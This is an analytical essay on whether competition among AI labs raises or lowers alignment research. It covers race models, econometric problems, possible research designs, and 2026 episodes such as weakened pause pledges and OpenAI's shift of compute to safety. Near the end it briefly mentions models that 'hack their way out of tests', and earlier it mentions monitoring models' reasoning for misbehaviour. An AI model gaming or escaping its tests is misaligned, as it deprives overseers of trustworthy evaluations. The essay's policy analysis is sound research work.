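If competition lowers the safety share of AI spending from 5% to 3%, it reduces safety research by $2 billion when total spending is held at $100 billion. But if companies would spend only $40 billion without rivals, competition increases safety research by $1 billion, from $2 billion to $3 billion. The claims that competition pays for alignment research and that competition crowds this research out could therefore both be right.

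The second row covers the case of equal investment. A regulator deciding whether two labs may merge needs the third row, because the merged lab would choose a new budget.

### How competition could act

Anthropic argues that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top". If one lab does good safety work, customers, regulators and job applicants come to expect the same of its rivals, which then have to follow. There is some evidence of imitation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that adopted frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic has since promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that are more effective than its own and cost about the same.

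But a company can write a framework without hiring any researchers. Governments were also pressing for them, so rivalry may not explain all 11. Evidence that labs compete on reputation has a similar weakness. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This shows that labs see safety as a selling point, but not how much research they do to support the claim.

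Recruitment could work the same way, since a researcher who cares about alignment can turn down a lab with no serious programme. Recruitment increases total output only if it brings new people into the field instead of moving alignment researchers between labs.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how competition could increase spending on safety. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money. Extra safety training reduces such accidents, so an agency that pays for it has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't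 receive the full value of its improvements.

Frontier labs correspond to the supplier in this model, but the main version has only one supplier, so we can learn little from it about competition between labs. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, so the argument applies better to product safety than to alignment.

Competition could also reduce alignment research by making labs hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company may lose market share to a less cautious one if it delays a release for more testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably divert time and resources from safety research. Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team at OpenAI was "struggling for compute" fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because a company with no rivals might also prefer to use its chips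 for paying customers.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the model closest to the question about equal investment. In its model, firms divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a smaller share of it into safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), firms in the model may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway.

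In the same model, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms but increases it when there are many. If that is true of real labs, competition and investment don't have separate effects that can be added together. The effect of an extra billion dollars would depend on how many labs there are, so any estimate would have to state the number it assumes.

Labs might also leave alignment research to one another. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci) shows that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. Labs have the same incentive to wait in alignment research, because they can read their rivals' published results for free.

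### Investment and the other causes

Investment pays for alignment researchers and their chips. It also draws engineers into AI who can later move to alignment, and it produces models worth studying. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general AI progress. For example, advances in reasoning models made it possible to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If he is right, much of today's alignment research would have been impossible in 2016, regardless of how many labs were competing.

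Other influences on safety research also changed over the same years. Public attention can attract students to the subject, new laws can require companies to test their models, and an incident can change a company's plans within days. Philanthropy pays for research that companies might not fund. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of about 5% of the safety papers whose text the conference tracker's developers could retrieve (120 of roughly 2,300).

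The tracker's data also limit how much competition between labs can explain directly. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so the three labs contributed to at most 232 papers, or 10% of the total. If competition had doubled their output, there would have been at most 116 fewer papers without it, a drop of only 5%.

Competition could explain more than this only if it affected researchers outside the labs, for example by giving academics better models to study. This agrees with the finding that most of the recent growth at these conferences came from outside the safety organisations. The labs' share of all alignment research is probably higher than 10%, because they publish much of their work elsewhere.

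### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Much of the theory about AI races goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model has the following assumptions:

- There are n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions always cost speed.
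- The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε ÷ n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

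s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this formula gives a result above 1, the teams take full precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here are the probabilities of disaster from their formulas for two sets of values:

| What teams know | μ = 1, e = 1: two teams | Five teams | μ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | Five teams |
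|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues model how careful each team is. Their model doesn't include research output or investment, so we can't use it as it stands to answer the causal question. But suppose each team has one unit of resources and spends a share s of it on safety research. With μ and e both equal to 1 and no information, two teams would spend half a unit each and five teams a fifth of a unit each. The safety share falls from 50% to 20%, but total safety spending is one unit in both cases. If the five teams had only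 two units between them, as the two teams did, they would spend a total of 0.4 units on safety. So on this reading, competition reduces total safety spending only when we hold investment constant.

The most important assumption is that safety work always slows a lab down. This is reasonable for a long series of tests before a release but doubtful for preference tuning, which a lab in a race might do more of because it also improves the product.

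### Why yearly data can't decide

The obvious way to test these theories is to collect about ten years of data on alignment papers, rival labs and AI investment, and fit an equation such as

papers = a + b × rivals + c × investment

Here b is the effect of one more rival at the same investment. The difficulty is that rivalry and investment rose together after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are hardly any years with many rivals and little investment, or the reverse. If the correlation between them is 0.97, which is an assumed value but a plausible one for two steeply rising series, it multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

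1 ÷ (1 − 0.97²) ≈ 17

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it becomes about four times as large. Suppose that with unrelated series, ten years of data would show that each extra rival adds 50 papers a year, with a 95% interval from 3 to 97. With a correlation of 0.97, the interval would run from about −145 to 245, so we couldn't tell whether competition increases the number of papers. Recovering the original precision would take roughly 170 years of such data.

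Using year-to-year changes instead of levels might reduce the correlation, but it leaves only nine observations, and the largest changes in both series probably came from the same few events. Controlling for public attention, philanthropy and regulation would use up most of the remaining degrees of freedom. Time lags further complicate the estimate, because a paper published this year may result from a grant or a hire two years ago.

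The other main problem is that investment may itself be a result of competition, and more data would not solve this. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI began to seek far more compute than it had planned, because it thought this was the only way to be at the frontier of AI research. In the invented example with $100 billion of spending, competition adds $3 billion of safety research by increasing investment and removes $2 billion by lowering the safety share. An equation that holds investment constant would measure only the $2 billion loss.

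Investment also increases competition, because investors' money allows new labs to start. Leaving investment out of the equation would therefore credit competition with work that the money would have paid for anyway. Competition and investment probably each increase the other, so an estimate of competition's total effect would be wrong whether or not the equation includes investment.

### Research designs that could do better

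#### Before and after an event

Researchers could compare alignment research before and after a sudden change in competition, most naturally the release of ChatGPT. Safety papers at the tracker's conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 370 in 2024. The comparison assumes that without ChatGPT the number of papers would have followed its earlier trend.

The release of ChatGPT increased rivalry, investment and public attention within a few months, and it gave researchers a new kind of product to study. The comparison could therefore show that ChatGPT and its consequences increased safety research, but not which consequence caused the increase.

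A merger of two frontier labs, or one lab's decision to stop competing, would better isolate the effect of competition if total investment stayed about the same. Anyone making the estimate would still need to know why it happened, because a lab that runs out of money may have cut its safety team long before it closes.

#### A panel of companies

A panel dataset covers the same companies over several periods, so researchers can compare each company with itself at different times. The Future of Life Institute's index is a possible starting point. Its 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, 35 of which were also in the previous edition.

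The number of rivals in the industry is nearly the same for every company at any one time, so it can't explain differences between them. Estimating the effect of competition therefore requires a measure of pressure that differs between companies, such as how far each company's best model is ahead of its closest rival's. This approach assumes that nothing else that affects safety research changes along with the lead, which is doubtful because a company that moves researchers from capabilities to safety may lose its lead as a result. It would then look as if pressure from rivals had increased the company's safety work.

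The index also grades practices and policies rather than the number of safety staff, and few companies have given the institute any staff numbers. A panel with better data could show how companies react when a rival catches up, but not how competition affects universities and non-profits.

#### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to competition with the change in a group that isn't. For example, suppose frontier labs published 20 safety papers a year before ChatGPT and 50 afterwards, while university groups went from 30 to 45. The labs gained 30 papers a year and the universities 15, so the estimated effect of competition on the labs is 15 papers a year.

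The key assumption is that without the added competition, both groups would have gained the same number of papers. An estimator can check whether the groups grew in parallel before the event, but this doesn't rule out a difference in funding afterwards. Investors gave most of their new money to the labs, so the 15 papers could be an effect of investment.

Universities are also exposed to competition, because labs recruit from them. If five researchers who each write one paper a year move from universities to labs, the labs gain five papers a year and the universities lose five. Subtracting the universities' change from the labs' would give an apparent gain of ten papers, even though the total hasn't changed.

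A comparison inside one company would avoid some of this. Researchers could compare safety work on the company's chatbots, which have many close rivals, with safety work on its scientific models, which have fewer. Both kinds of model have the same owner and reputation. But the company can still move money between them, and the result might not apply to other companies.

#### Other industries

Car makers, aircraft makers and drug companies have long records of safety research and many mergers. A researcher could test whether the share of their research spending that went to safety rose or fell when the number of competitors changed. To apply the answer to AI, we would have to assume that AI companies face similar incentives.

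Evidence from aviation might make competition look better for safety than it is in AI. An airline's customers know when a plane has crashed, and investigators can usually find the cause. Some harm from AI is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is like this.

Computer security may be a closer comparison. Tsoy points out that the travel-agency model's formula for the cost of AI accidents is mathematically identical to one that Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches in 2002. Other industries could show whether competition ever increases safety research, and by roughly how much, but they can't settle the question for AI.

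#### Experiments with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of an AI race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to the player's own risk, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

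This is evidence that pressure from a rival can make people less careful. It doesn't test the effect of having more rivals, because everyone faced the same competitive structure and only the maximum risk varied. An experiment closer to the causal question would compare groups of two and five players with the same total budget. It would also let players pay for research that makes safe development faster later, since the choice between safe and unsafe development measures precautions, not investment in research.

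### Two episodes from 2026

#### Weaker pause pledges

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the four companies made their conditions depend on competitors.

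*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps explain such conditions. In its model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each step risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from another step, each firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too.

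If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop eventually, though no earlier than a monopolist would. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused.

The weakened pledges are fairly good evidence that rivalry affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence of how much it affects what they do. A company has an obvious reason to blame its competitors when it gives up a promise that is hard to keep.

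The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also gave a reason for changing the policy that was unrelated to rivals. It argued that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

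The change was also smaller than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

None of this measures alignment research. A pause pledge covers when a company trains and releases models, and the company's safety researchers might produce more or less during a pause. Anthropic argues that careful developers who paused while others continued would lose their ability to do safety research. If so, dropping the pledge could increase how much of it gets done.

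The new policy also includes a public list of safety goals, some of which require research, such as using interpretability in tests of Claude's alignment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for these goals, which would have given outsiders something to count.

#### OpenAI's move of compute to safety

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI moved compute to alignment research and monitoring. It also said on 18 August that the new security requirements had imposed great costs and delays on its frontier research. When it moved paused work to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment.

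OpenAI had about as many rivals in August as in June, so the number of rivals can't explain the shift. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab under strong competition will sometimes accept delays for safety. This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which every lab cuts safety as far as it can.

OpenAI's motive is harder to determine. Joshua Saxe, quoted by thezvi, thought the company was acting in its own interest, since models that hack their way out of tests are less useful and create legal risks. Even a monopolist would want to fix those problems. Competition might still have affected the response, either by making OpenAI keen to repair its reputation or by making it resume work sooner.

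A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the incident either. OpenAI also attributes its slowdown to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and to rapid progress in its internal research. It told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company has an interest in presenting the measures as planned, but Astra's abilities would probably have led to some of them even without the attack.

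We can't infer total output from the move, because OpenAI gave no figure for its alignment compute before or after. Some alignment experiments may have produced less for a while, since the restrictions applied to research in general. To estimate the effect on the whole field, we would also need to know whether other labs increased their own safety work in response or left that work to OpenAI.

### Data that would permit an answer

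An estimator would need records in which rivalry and investment sometimes move separately. The most useful would be:

- alignment staff and compute at each frontier lab, every quarter, under one strict definition and starting several years before ChatGPT
- each lab's total research budget, with the reasons for large changes, so that money raised to keep up with a rival is separate from money that would have come anyway
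- a measure of how close each lab's rivals are, based on something other than its own safety decisions
- the careers of individual researchers, to distinguish new alignment researchers from those who changed employer
- alignment research at universities, non-profits and government institutes over the same period, with its sources of funding
- the dates of incidents, new laws and large grants

Most of these records already exist inside companies, and an auditor could collect them without publishing each company's figures. But the records would cover only about ten companies, so they could reveal a large effect but probably not a small one.

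The best opportunity to separate the effect of competition from that of investment growth would be the exit of a major lab for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a legal dispute between its owners. Researchers could then compare alignment research at the lab's closest competitors with that at other labs, with and without adjusting for changes in their budgets. The adjusted comparison would estimate the effect of competition at equal investment, while the unadjusted one would include the effect of competition on investment. Career records would show whether the departed lab's alignment researchers left the field or continued elsewhere.
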